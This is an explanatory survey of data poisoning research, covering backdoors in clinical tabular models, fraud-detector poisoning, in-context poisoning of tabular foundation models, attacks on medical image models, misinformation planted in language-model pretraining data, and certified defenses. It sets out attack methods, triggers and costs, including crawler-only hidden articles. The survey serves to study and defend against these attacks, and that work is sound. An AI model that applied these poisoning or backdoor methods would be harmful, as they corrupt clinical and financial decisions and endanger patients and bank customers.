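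With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 98% of the time on the simplest of four models. An earlier attack that altered the measured values needed to poison 3% of the data to do as well. Performance on ordinary patients barely changed. The attack could make survivors look likely to die, or make patients who were likely to die look likely to survive.

Relabeling patients who died as survivors did lower the models' performance on ordinary patients when it affected 5% of the training records. Only 13.5% of the records were of patients who died, so the attack mislabeled more than a third of the deaths. A low overall poisoning rate can therefore corrupt a large share of the class that matters most.

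Joe and colleagues also limited the backdoor to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only those patients' records, the trigger affected everyone. The attacker therefore also had to add the trigger to some lighter patients' records and leave their labels correct, so that the models learned to ignore it in those patients.

The attack is very hard to carry out outside the laboratory. The attacker must control the dataset before its release, then later make a real patient's record match the chosen pattern over 48 hours. An insider could edit a stored record, but might find it easier to change the prediction itself. The attack is also unlikely to work on a model that does not use the mask, so developers may be able to defend against it by leaving the mask out, although this could make the model somewhat less accurate.

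### Triggers across numbers and categories

Neural networks for tables are a newer target. Many are transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they process columns instead of words. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues planted strong backdoors in such models and in XGBoost, a gradient boosting model. One version of their attack left every label correct.

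Categorical columns make it harder to search for a trigger, because an attacker cannot increase a value like "married" by a small amount. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) encodes categories as numbers so that one trigger can use both categorical and numerical columns.

They then looked for the poisoned rows with Isolation Forest, which had found some of the poison in malware datasets. In a census table with 520 poisoned rows, 2% of the total, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them genuine. Another method, DBSCAN, caught 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 genuine ones, more than half the table. Restricting Isolation Forest to the most important features might help, as it did with malware. Removing suspicious neurons from the trained network did not work well either. On a table of poker hands, the backdoor still succeeded after removal 66% of the time on one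 transformer and 75% on another.

### Fraud that enters the training data as legitimate

A bank's fraud detector learns from past payments labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. If the detector misses a fraud, the bank may label the payment legitimate until the customer complains. A detector retrained before then learns to treat the fraud as normal, so the fraudster has poisoned the training data without access to the bank's records.

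Fraud is also rare, so each missed case has more influence on the detector. Suppose a bank has a million payments, of which 2,000 are known frauds. If a criminal gets 200 more frauds past the detector and they are labeled legitimate, they make up only 0.02% of the training data, but there are a tenth as many of them as known frauds. If they resemble one another, the training data may contain more examples of that pattern labeled legitimate than labeled fraud.

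*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates this attack. The criminal has taken over customers' accounts or devices and can see how they normally spend. The criminal uses a set of rules to generate payments with inconspicuous amounts and times, checks with a surrogate model whether they look legitimate, and submits those that pass. Any payment the bank accepts enters its next training set as legitimate, so the criminal can gradually steal larger amounts.

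The criminal controls only the raw details of each payment, such as the amount, recipient and time. The detector's features also depend on the customer's history, so the criminal has to find a sequence of real payments that produces the intended feature values.

The simulated criminal with full knowledge of the detector stole up to €1 million from 30 customers without being noticed. When the criminal had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack between 55% and 91% of the time. The attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000 depending on the setting.

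These totals include money that the criminal would have stolen by evasion alone, so they overstate the effect of poisoning. The legitimate payments came from two real bank datasets, but the frauds were artificial.

As a defense, Paladini and colleagues altered legitimate payments to imitate this kind of fraud, found the ones the detector missed, and added them to the training set labeled as fraud. Against criminals with limited knowledge, this either stopped the attack completely or reduced the amount stolen by 32% to 96%. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%. The defense worked less well on a detector that relies on human analysts to label selected payments, and sometimes made matters worse.

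They doubt that TRIM would work here. The fraudulent payments imitate normal ones, so they may not produce large errors, and they harm only the chosen victims. A bank could also wait a few months before training on new payments, so that more complaints arrive first, but the detector would then learn about new kinds of fraud more slowly.

Credit scoring has even longer delays, because a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. The wait slows an attacker who poisons the data through real loans, but not an insider who can enter a false outcome.

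### Models that read the table when they predict

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, can remove the delay between poisoning and its effect. Developers train them in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A bank then gives the model a set of labeled rows, called the context, along with a new row to classify. The model predicts the new row's label without further training, so the context takes the place of training data. If the context comes directly from a working database, a false row can affect the very next prediction.

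Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a simple attack. The attacker copies the row they want misclassified, gives the copy the wrong label and puts it in the context. The table shows how often this reversed a correct prediction in contexts of at most 2,400 rows.

| False copies | TabICL, average of 30 datasets | TabPFN, average of 30 datasets | TabICL, credit | TabPFN, credit | TabICL, card fraud | TabPFN, card fraud |
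|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 3% | 15% | 55% | 63% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 20% | 39% | 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 90% | 73% | 100% | 100% |

A copy with the correct label almost never reversed a prediction, so the wrong label caused the effect. Predictions for other rows hardly changed.

The card fraud results give little evidence about whether the attack can hide fraud. Only 0.2% of those payments were fraudulent, so each context contained about four frauds, and at most 5 of the 30 test payments were frauds. The high success rates therefore come mostly from legitimate payments that the attack made look fraudulent.

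TabPFN predicts by giving each context row a weight and adding up the weights for each label. When one false copy reversed a prediction, it received only 31% of the weight on average. But it also raised the combined weight of genuine rows with the same label from 11% to 45%, and together they outweighed the rows with the correct label.

Alparslan ran the same attack on models trained on the poisoned rows. One false copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions by random forests, 52% by CatBoost (a gradient boosting model), and 1.8% by logistic regression. Random forests resist random corruption but are vulnerable here because the false copy matches the target. Each tree in a standard forest learns from a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given row. If the sample includes the copy and the tree keeps splitting until each final group has only one label, the target ends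 up in the copy's group and gets the wrong label. Most of the trees then vote for the attacker's answer. Logistic regression fits a few weights to all the rows, so one row among thousands barely changes them.

This attack requires adding a row with a false outcome, which an ordinary loan applicant could not do alone. Alparslan points out that an employee who records outcomes and also applies for a loan would be well placed to do it. The employee could delete the false row after the decision, leaving no trace in the table.

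Backdoors can also be planted in a model's context. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) placed 10 poisoned rows in a context of 2,000, and the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on TabPFN and TabICL. They tested only network traffic, and their main trigger set some features to ten standard deviations above the average, which would be easy to spot in a patient's record. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labeled rows to include did no consistent damage.

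Alparslan found exact copies easily by checking the context for duplicates of each new row before making a prediction. This check caught every false copy but also flagged 2% of ordinary test rows. It would miss a near-copy, and Alparslan did not test how well an attack using near-copies would work. Alparslan also recommends restricting who can write to the source table and recording the context behind each prediction, so that an investigator can find a false row even after someone deletes it.

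## Medical images and medical language models

Hospitals also use models that read X-rays, photographs of skin, and written notes. Attackers can poison these models in the same ways as other image and text models, but medical training data has its own weaknesses. Only a specialist can say whether a mole is cancerous, for example, so labels are expensive and datasets are often small. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, put specialized imaging datasets at 10,000 to 50,000 images. As with medical tables, a few false examples can therefore make up a noticeable share of the data.

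False labels are also easy to mistake for honest errors. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that medical datasets already contain many wrong labels, because doctors disagree or have biases and automatic labeling tools make mistakes.

To get enough examples, developers often combine data from several hospitals, which gives more people a chance to tamper with it. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could add or change examples as part of their normal work.

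### How an average hides one diagnosis

Suppose an attacker has relabeled melanomas as harmless in a skin cancer model's training data, and a hospital tests the model on 1,000 photographs. Most show harmless moles, 80 show a common, slow-growing cancer, and 20 show melanoma, which is more dangerous.

| Diagnosis | Photographs | Correct, clean model | Correct, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 900 | 855 | 855 |
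| Common cancer | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Melanoma | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 929 |

Accuracy falls from 94.3% to 92.9%, a difference that could arise by chance between two test sets of this size, but the share of melanomas the model detects falls from 80% to 10%. The hospital would notice the problem if it calculated accuracy separately for each of the three diagnoses and averaged the results, because that average falls from 88% to 65%.

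This check needs correct test labels. If the attacker had also relabeled the melanomas in the test data, the poisoned model's wrong answers would match the wrong labels.

### Missed pneumonia in one group of patients

Kulkarni and colleagues aimed their attack at one group of patients instead of one diagnosis. They used 26,684 chest X-rays from a public competition to train and test a convolutional network that detects signs of pneumonia. In each experiment, they chose a group by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia labels to "no finding". They changed labels in the training data and in the validation data, which developers use to check a model during training, but not in the test data.

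The network then missed more pneumonia in the targeted group. Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. The harm could spread to similar patients. For example, changing the labels of males under 20 also affected females under 20. Most of the bias carried over to two outside collections with more than 420,000 X-rays in total. The bias against patients under 20 did not, because those collections contain no children.

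Whether these attacks are undetectable, as the paper calls them, depends on the size of the targeted group. Suppose a model normally misses 20% of pneumonia cases, and an attack makes it miss 90% of the cases in one group. The overall miss rate rises to only 23.5% if that group has 5% of all cases, but to 51.5% if the group is women, with 45% of cases. A hospital would probably notice the larger increase.

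Kulkarni and colleagues recommend that datasets report patients' demographics and that developers test their models on each group separately. Omitting the demographics does not stop an attacker, because neural networks can often infer a patient's age or sex from the image.

### Skin cancer models with adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers add altered examples to the training data so the model learns to resist such alterations. Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, tested whether this protects skin cancer models from poisoning, using skin lesion images from ISIC, a public archive. The attack altered outliers (training examples unlike the rest) at a poisoning rate of 10%.

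The test set had 151 cases, of which 115 were benign, 24 malignant and 12 indeterminate. The table shows how many cases each model got wrong.

| Model | Benign, clean | Benign, poisoned | Malignant, clean | Malignant, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 3 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Random forest | 5 | 63 | 20 | 13 |
| Neural network | 2 | 27 | 24 | 14 |

The models trained on unpoisoned data were useless for finding cancer. Two got every malignant case wrong but were about 78% accurate overall because most cases were benign. A model that always answered "benign" would have been 76% accurate.

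Poisoning mainly reduced accuracy on benign cases. After the attack, the random forest and the neural network classified more malignant cases correctly but misclassified many more benign ones. In a clinic, these errors could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

Paracha concludes that adversarial training protected the neural network but not the other two models. The evidence is weak because the thesis gives conflicting results. In one table, the neural network's accuracy falls only from 72% to 70%, but the counts above imply that its error rate rose from 22% to 32%. The count of 25 errors on 24 malignant cases for the poisoned support vector machine is impossible, and the model's reported accuracy of 36% matches its error rate in the other table. There is also little reason to expect protection, since the altered examples came from a method designed for evasion.

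### Triggers in X-rays and skin photographs

Backdoors also work on medical images. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted one in a network that detects several diseases in chest X-rays. The trigger changed only a few pixels, and the attacker could influence training only by supplying images. On clean X-rays, the backdoored network still had an AUC of up to 0.85.

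A network that explains its answers can also have a backdoor. *Birds look like cars* (2025) tested PIP-Net, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples it has learned. The attack placed one of four triggers in a random corner of skin photographs and bone X-rays, which changed the network's answer for about 85% of the images. This figure counts any changed answer, including cases where the network calls a harmless mole cancer.

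Researchers have also hidden triggers in an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one such attack that covered skin lesion, kidney tumor and endoscopy images. According to the paper, hospital security teams have few ready-made tools for finding backdoors.

### Models that hospitals train together

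Hospitals can use federated learning to train a shared model without exchanging patient records. In the simplest version, a server averages the parameter changes that the hospitals send.

Suppose 50 hospitals take part, and 49 of them would leave one parameter unchanged. If the other sends a change of −5, the average change is −0.1. The server could limit the size of each change to 0.5, so that one hospital can move the average by only 0.01 per round. But over ten rounds, that hospital could still move the parameter by 0.1.

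The honest hospitals' updates will push the parameter back if the change makes the model worse on their own patients, but not if it affects only images that contain a trigger or show a cancer so rare that none of those hospitals has a case.

Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario of this kind, in which one of 20 to 50 hospitals sharing a pathology model makes it misclassify rare cancers. Nobody has tested that scenario. The closest evidence they cite is a simulation of language model fine-tuning, in which one malicious participant with 250 poisoned examples succeeded at least 60% of the time.

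Rejecting unusual updates may not stop such an attack, because the attacker can make an update look ordinary. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws make hospitals reluctant to compare patient records across sites, even though the laws allow such comparisons under certain conditions. This reluctance could delay detection.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

Some clinical language models are trained on specialized text. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, BioBERT was trained on biomedical articles and GatorTron on hospital records with identifying details removed. General chatbots, which also answer medical questions, are trained mostly on web text.

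In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on medical misinformation in web text. They chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that the Pile, the text collection they used, contained more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles. They then made copies of the Pile in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field, and trained new models on those copies.

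The poisoned models gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects. The researchers then gradually reduced the share of misinformation in the training data. The smallest share they reported as harmful was 0.001%, at which more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information.

That 7% is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% at the same share of poisoned data. If this means 4.8 percentage points and both figures describe the same models, clean models gave harmful answers about 2% of the time. If it is a relative increase, the clean rate was already close to 7%, and poisoning made little difference.

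The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. A share of 0.001% would be 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. The team did not poison LLaMA 2 itself, although a summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, suggests that they did. The estimate assumes that an attacker needs to poison the same share of a larger dataset. That may be true for false medical claims, because a larger dataset also contains more correct text that contradicts them. A rare trigger, like the one in the 250-document experiment, has no correct text to contradict it.

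An attacker would still have to get the articles into a training set. NYU Langone describes how a web page could hide a fake article from visitors in code that a web crawler might collect. Its example is an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used. One likely reason is that a benchmark covers many subjects, so few of its questions concern the targeted topics. Many benchmarks are also multiple choice, so they do not test what a model would write in its own words.

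Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar effect with a single false statement about the spleen. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on the false statement and another on the true one, then tested both on MMLU, a general test with 14,042 questions. The poisoned copy scored 0.2 percentage points lower than the other copy. Both scored about 8 points below the original model, so the additional training caused most of the decline.

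Asking a model directly about a false fact can also fail to show that the fact affects its decisions. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then used the models' answers to a series of yes-or-no questions to pick each capital from eight cities. When asked directly, the smallest model still preferred the correct capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 picks that changed from the correct capital to the false one. A clinical model might likewise answer a question about a drug correctly and still give poor advice that depends on the same fact, though this experiment did not test medical decisions.

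Developers can poison a medical model during fine-tuning with little effect on its benchmark scores. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean versions on three medical benchmarks.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models with carefully written prompts and instruction tuning, but neither worked. Checking the models' answers worked better. Their program finds the medical terms in an answer and looks up the relationships between them in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which drug treats which disease. If an answer recommends a drug for a disease and the graph has no such link, the program flags the answer.

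The program caught 91.9% of harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision (the share of flagged passages that were harmful) of 81.3%, but the program's F1 score of 85.7% implies a precision closer to 80%.

The precision would be lower in ordinary use if harmful passages were less common than in the test. If half the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80% would mean that the program wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, among 1,000 passages of which 70 were harmful, it would catch 64 and also flag about 214 harmless ones, so fewer than one in four flagged passages would be harmful.

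The check works on any language model and doesn't require knowing how the attacker poisoned it, but it can only be as accurate as the graph. A graph that lacks a new treatment could cause a false alarm, and one that still lists an abandoned treatment could cause the check to miss bad advice. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, contains outdated treatments.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

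Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise health care AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They also say that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

Most of the summarized evidence comes from general benchmarks. The evidence on medical imaging comes largely from tests with CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of ordinary photographs, plus some medical datasets. The figures for clinical language models come from experiments with standard text datasets. These results make attacks on clinical models plausible, but they do not establish a single range for all of them.

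The number also depends on the attacker's goal. Paracha's test set was a quarter of the data, so the full dataset had about 600 images, and poisoning 10% of them would mean changing only about 60. In the pneumonia attack, by contrast, the false labels conflict with correct labels for similar patients. Changing 100 labels would probably do far more harm in a group with 200 pneumonia cases than in one with 10,000.

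Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgment rather than measurement, that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack. In their most elaborate scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms, software records the visits, and the health system later trains its models on the records. They rate their confidence in this scenario as low and say that it has no precedent. As a defense, they propose having several different models check one another and sending disagreements to doctors, but nobody has validated this for their scenarios.

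### No documented attack on a clinical model

Abtahi and colleagues state that none of their eight scenarios is a documented incident, and there is no well-documented case of someone poisoning a clinical model in use. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a hospital could mistake a poisoned model's errors for ordinary bias.

The closest public example is an experiment with an invented disease, "bixonimania". Smithsonian Magazine reports that a team led by the Swedish researcher Osmanovic Thunström described the disease in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. Chatbots later described it as real, even though the preprints contained obvious jokes, including a lead author whose name means "lying loser".

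As with the Pravda network, the chatbots could have learned the claim in training or found it by searching the web. Clinical tools that look up documents before answering are also exposed to any false material they contain. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack that poisons the images and text a medical system retrieves. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk for such tools than poisoned training data.

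## The same attack compared across datasets and models

Results from separate papers cannot be ranked directly. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) quotes two results on handwritten digits. Adding 3% poison raised the error of logistic regression by 23 percentage points and that of a support vector machine by 8. This difference may not come from the learners, because the two experiments used different attacks and the support vector machine's owner had removed outliers first. A fair comparison keeps the attack and the poisoning rate the same and changes only the data or the learner.

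### An upper limit on the damage

Testing a defense against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated an approximate limit on the damage from any indiscriminate attack. The victim removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining examples. The classifier's average loss on clean data is then at most about

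$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}, \theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, which has $n$ examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one.
- $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of examples that the outlier filter accepts.
- $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The researchers used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 whenever the classifier gets an example wrong.

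The limit holds because training minimizes the total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed the total for any other parameters $\theta$. For a fixed $\theta$, each poisoned example adds at most the largest loss that the filter allows.

Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 2. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08, so the poisoned classifier gets at most about 8% of clean examples wrong. If the filter accepted examples with a loss of 10, the limit would be 32%.

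The limit is approximate because it assumes that the classifier does about as well on new data as on clean training data, and that the filter does not discard important clean examples. The calculation also produces an attack by repeatedly finding the example with the largest loss that the filter accepts, adding it to the poisoned data and adjusting the classifier.

Steinhardt and colleagues applied this method to several datasets. Their filter removed examples far from the center of their class, and at first it used the true centers. On images of the digits 1 and 7, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 movie reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

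They attribute the difference to the reviews' 89,527 word features. Most of these words are poor indicators of whether the reviewer liked the movie, so they do not move the two classes further apart, but the attacker can change each one.

In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centers from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the digit dataset was still safe. With 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated centers until the filter accepted harmful examples, and the error reached 40% on digits and 22% on dogs and fish.

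A model that resists indiscriminate attacks may still be vulnerable to targeted ones. Shafahi and colleagues used a very similar task with dogs and fish, and changed the model's answer on a chosen photograph with a single poisoned image, although they did not use an outlier filter.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to get past five kinds of filter. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 3% to 24% on Enron email. The attacks placed the poison in a few tight clusters, so a filter that flags isolated examples missed it.

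They also found that regularization, which limits the size of a model's weights, can make poisoning worse. Although regularization reduces the influence of any single example, it also makes the classifier less able to fit a few poisoned examples, so their losses stay high and they continue to affect the decision boundary.

These limits do not cover neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training toward a poor solution that the calculation does not consider. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) seeks exact guarantees, even against an attacker who knows the model's parameters at every training step. It assumes that poisoning does not change the order in which the model processes the training examples.

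The accuracy a defense guarantees can also be far lower than the accuracy models keep under known attacks. One defense splits the 60,000 MNIST digits into 1,200 parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. In the worst case, 600 poisoned images could corrupt half the votes, so the defense guarantees no correct answers. Yet Suya and colleagues report that the strongest known attack lowered a neural network's accuracy only from 99% to about 90%, even with three times as much poison and without this defense.

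### Class separation, spread and room for poison

Suya and colleagues tested four attacks on undefended linear classifiers. The attacks did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. The researchers attribute the differences to how far apart the classes are, how much each class varies, and how extreme a poisoned example can be.

Two invented datasets show how these properties interact. Suppose two factories each sort 100 short and 100 long bolts by length. In both, short bolts average 20 mm and lengths within each class have a standard deviation of 1 mm. Long bolts average 30 mm in the first factory but only 23 mm in the second. The sorting program puts its cutoff halfway between the two classes' average lengths. An attacker adds six false records (3%) to each dataset, all labeled "short" and given the greatest length the database accepts.

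| Average lengths | Longest length accepted | Cutoff before | Cutoff after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 mm | 35 mm | 25.0 mm | 25.4 mm | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 20 and 30 mm | 70 mm | 25.0 mm | 26.4 mm | almost 0% | 0.01% |
| 20 and 23 mm | 35 mm | 21.5 mm | 21.9 mm | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 and 23 mm | 70 mm | 21.5 mm | 22.9 mm | 6.7% | 23.4% |

The poison moves the cutoff by the same distance in both factories, but only the second has many bolts near the cutoff. Checking for absurd lengths would prevent most of the damage in the second factory. The damage also depends on the spread of lengths. If lengths in the first factory had a standard deviation of 3.3 mm, its classes would overlap as much as those in the second, and the attack with 70 mm records would raise its errors from 6.7% to 8.4%.

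For two classes with bell-shaped distributions in one dimension, Suya and colleagues prove that the best attack puts all the poison at the ends of the permitted range with the wrong labels. If the poison is strong enough, it can even make the classifier swap the two classes, which would turn an error of 6.7% into 93.3%. Their proof covers a simplified linear classifier whose single weight can only be 1 or −1.

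Real examples have many features, but a linear classifier combines them into one score, $w^{\top}x$. Suya and colleagues therefore measure all three properties along this score, using the weights $w$ of a classifier trained on clean data:

- Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes.
- Room is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted example can have.

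The table shows the results for a linear support vector machine with 3% poison. Adult is a set of census records, and filtered Enron leaves out the emails closest to the boundary.

| Dataset | Error before | Increase in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
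| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier's accuracy before an attack does not indicate how vulnerable it is. Filtered Enron had the lowest initial error and the most damage, while Adult had the highest initial error and little damage. The Adult result, however, depends on measuring only the records that the clean classifier got right. The comparison also covers only seven datasets, of which three are pairs of digits and two are versions of the same email collection.

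An experiment on the digits 1 and 7 gives better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers changed only the range of pixel values allowed in poisoned images and left the clean data alone. As they raised the limit to ten times the normal maximum, the increase in error caused by the attack grew steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Images with pixel values above the normal maximum could not exist in practice.

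An outlier filter on Enron reduced the room for poison enough to raise separation divided by room from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter, because the classes overlapped as much as before and even moderate poison did a lot of damage.

Better features can increase the separation. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, features from better-trained image networks made poisoning less harmful. This may be one reason to start from a good pretrained network, provided nobody has poisoned it.

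The explanation works less well for neural networks. With similar small networks, CIFAR-10 had worse separation than MNIST and poisoning did more damage, as expected. With a larger network, CIFAR-10 had better separation than MNIST had on the small one, yet poisoning raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for MNIST. Separation and room for poison therefore cannot yet predict which combination of data and network is safer.

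### Why some individual inputs are easier to attack

The Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes that a targeted attack needs more poisoned examples when the targeted input is easier to learn. If the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify that input correctly, then under the conjecture a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$.

With 50,000 training examples, $N/n$ is 500 if 100 clean examples are enough to learn the right answer, and 5 for an unusual input that takes 10,000 clean examples. The conjecture does not give the constant needed to turn these figures into exact limits, and $n$ is usually unknown.

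In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also find that some inputs are much harder to poison than others. They use information from a clean model to predict which test examples will be easy or hard. An average success rate over random targets doesn't show this variation, so they recommend judging attacks on the hardest targets. Defenders should instead start by protecting the targets that are easiest to poison.

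### Comparing learners under equal poisoning

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels in four network security datasets, then trained six learning algorithms on each. On average, single decision trees were affected most and random forests least. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, flipping 15% of the labels lowered accuracy by 15% for a decision tree and 8.5% for a random forest. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, which offsets the errors that a single tree can make by building branches around wrong labels.

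The rest of their ranking is less reliable. Their tables of attack success give identical figures for support vector machines and naive Bayes at every poisoning rate on all four datasets, which is very unlikely for two such different algorithms. Some success rates are also negative, which is impossible for a share of examples.

One of their experiments shows that an algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. With 25% of labels flipped on a botnet dataset, a nearest-neighbor classifier was 69% accurate when it used 3 neighbors and 89% accurate when it used 15. On clean data, both versions were about 97% accurate.

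*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares three learners under label flipping and a backdoor attack. Each model trained on 8,000 images of digits or clothing. The backdoor attack added a small white square to images as the trigger and changed their labels. The table shows the results with 20% of labels flipped and with a backdoor in 5% of the images.

| Learner | Accuracy lost to flipping, digits (points) | Accuracy lost to flipping, clothing (points) | Backdoor success, digits | Backdoor success, clothing |
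|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.1 | 5.0 | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.0 | 6.0 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Random forest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 99.2% |

Flipped labels barely affected random forests, but the backdoor worked as well on them as on the other models, because the backdoored images all had the same wrong label. The test cannot show which model resists backdoors best, because the backdoor succeeded close to 100% of the time on every model even at 5% poisoning, the lowest rate tried.

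### Are trees or neural networks weaker?

Neither claim holds in general. *Outlier Oriented Poisoning Attack*, from the same research group as the study of six algorithms, used a different attack and found a different order of vulnerability among the algorithms. With 15% poison on a small dataset of iris flowers, decision trees lost the least accuracy (12%), followed by random forests (18%), and naive Bayes lost 56%.

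When Aryal and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, a decision tree's accuracy at detecting malware fell from 60% to 40% on separate test data. They still concluded that decision trees and random forests were robust malware detectors. On the training data, the decision tree's accuracy fell only from 99.96% to 96.5%, but a tree that memorizes wrong labels also scores well on that data.

Their test results are too erratic to rank the learners. The decision tree scored 60% on clean data, while calling every file malware would score 65% if the test set had the same mix of files as the whole dataset. A neural network improved from 72% to 83% when they flipped 10% of the labels, and a support vector machine did better with 20% flipped than with 10%.

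Neural networks also resist poisoning better in some experiments than in others. Lan and colleagues' mislabeled Android apps hurt a neural network far more than gradient boosting, but the neural network was harder to backdoor in Severi and colleagues' network flow experiments. Results can depend on the type of attack too, since random forests resist random label flips but not the false copies in Alparslan's experiment.

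### Attack conditions in each domain

The table gives the lowest effective amount of poison described in the earlier sections, with the conditions that made it possible. These amounts cannot be used to rank the domains by risk, because the attackers had different capabilities and goals.

| Domain | Who supplies samples | Where labels come from | Usual learner | Limits on valid poison | Usual goal | Lowest effective amount and attacker's powers |
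|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Anyone who sends mail | Users or staff | Word-count filters | Attacker writes the body but not the headers | Block legitimate mail | About 10 emails in 1,000 kept 94% of target emails from being classified as legitimate; attacker guessed half the target's words |
| Worm signatures and traffic anomalies | Anyone who sends traffic | No human labels | Pattern extraction, PCA | Must be real traffic | Hide attacks or block innocent traffic | Two machines got chosen web pages blocked in at least 8 of 10 rounds; attacker only sent traffic |
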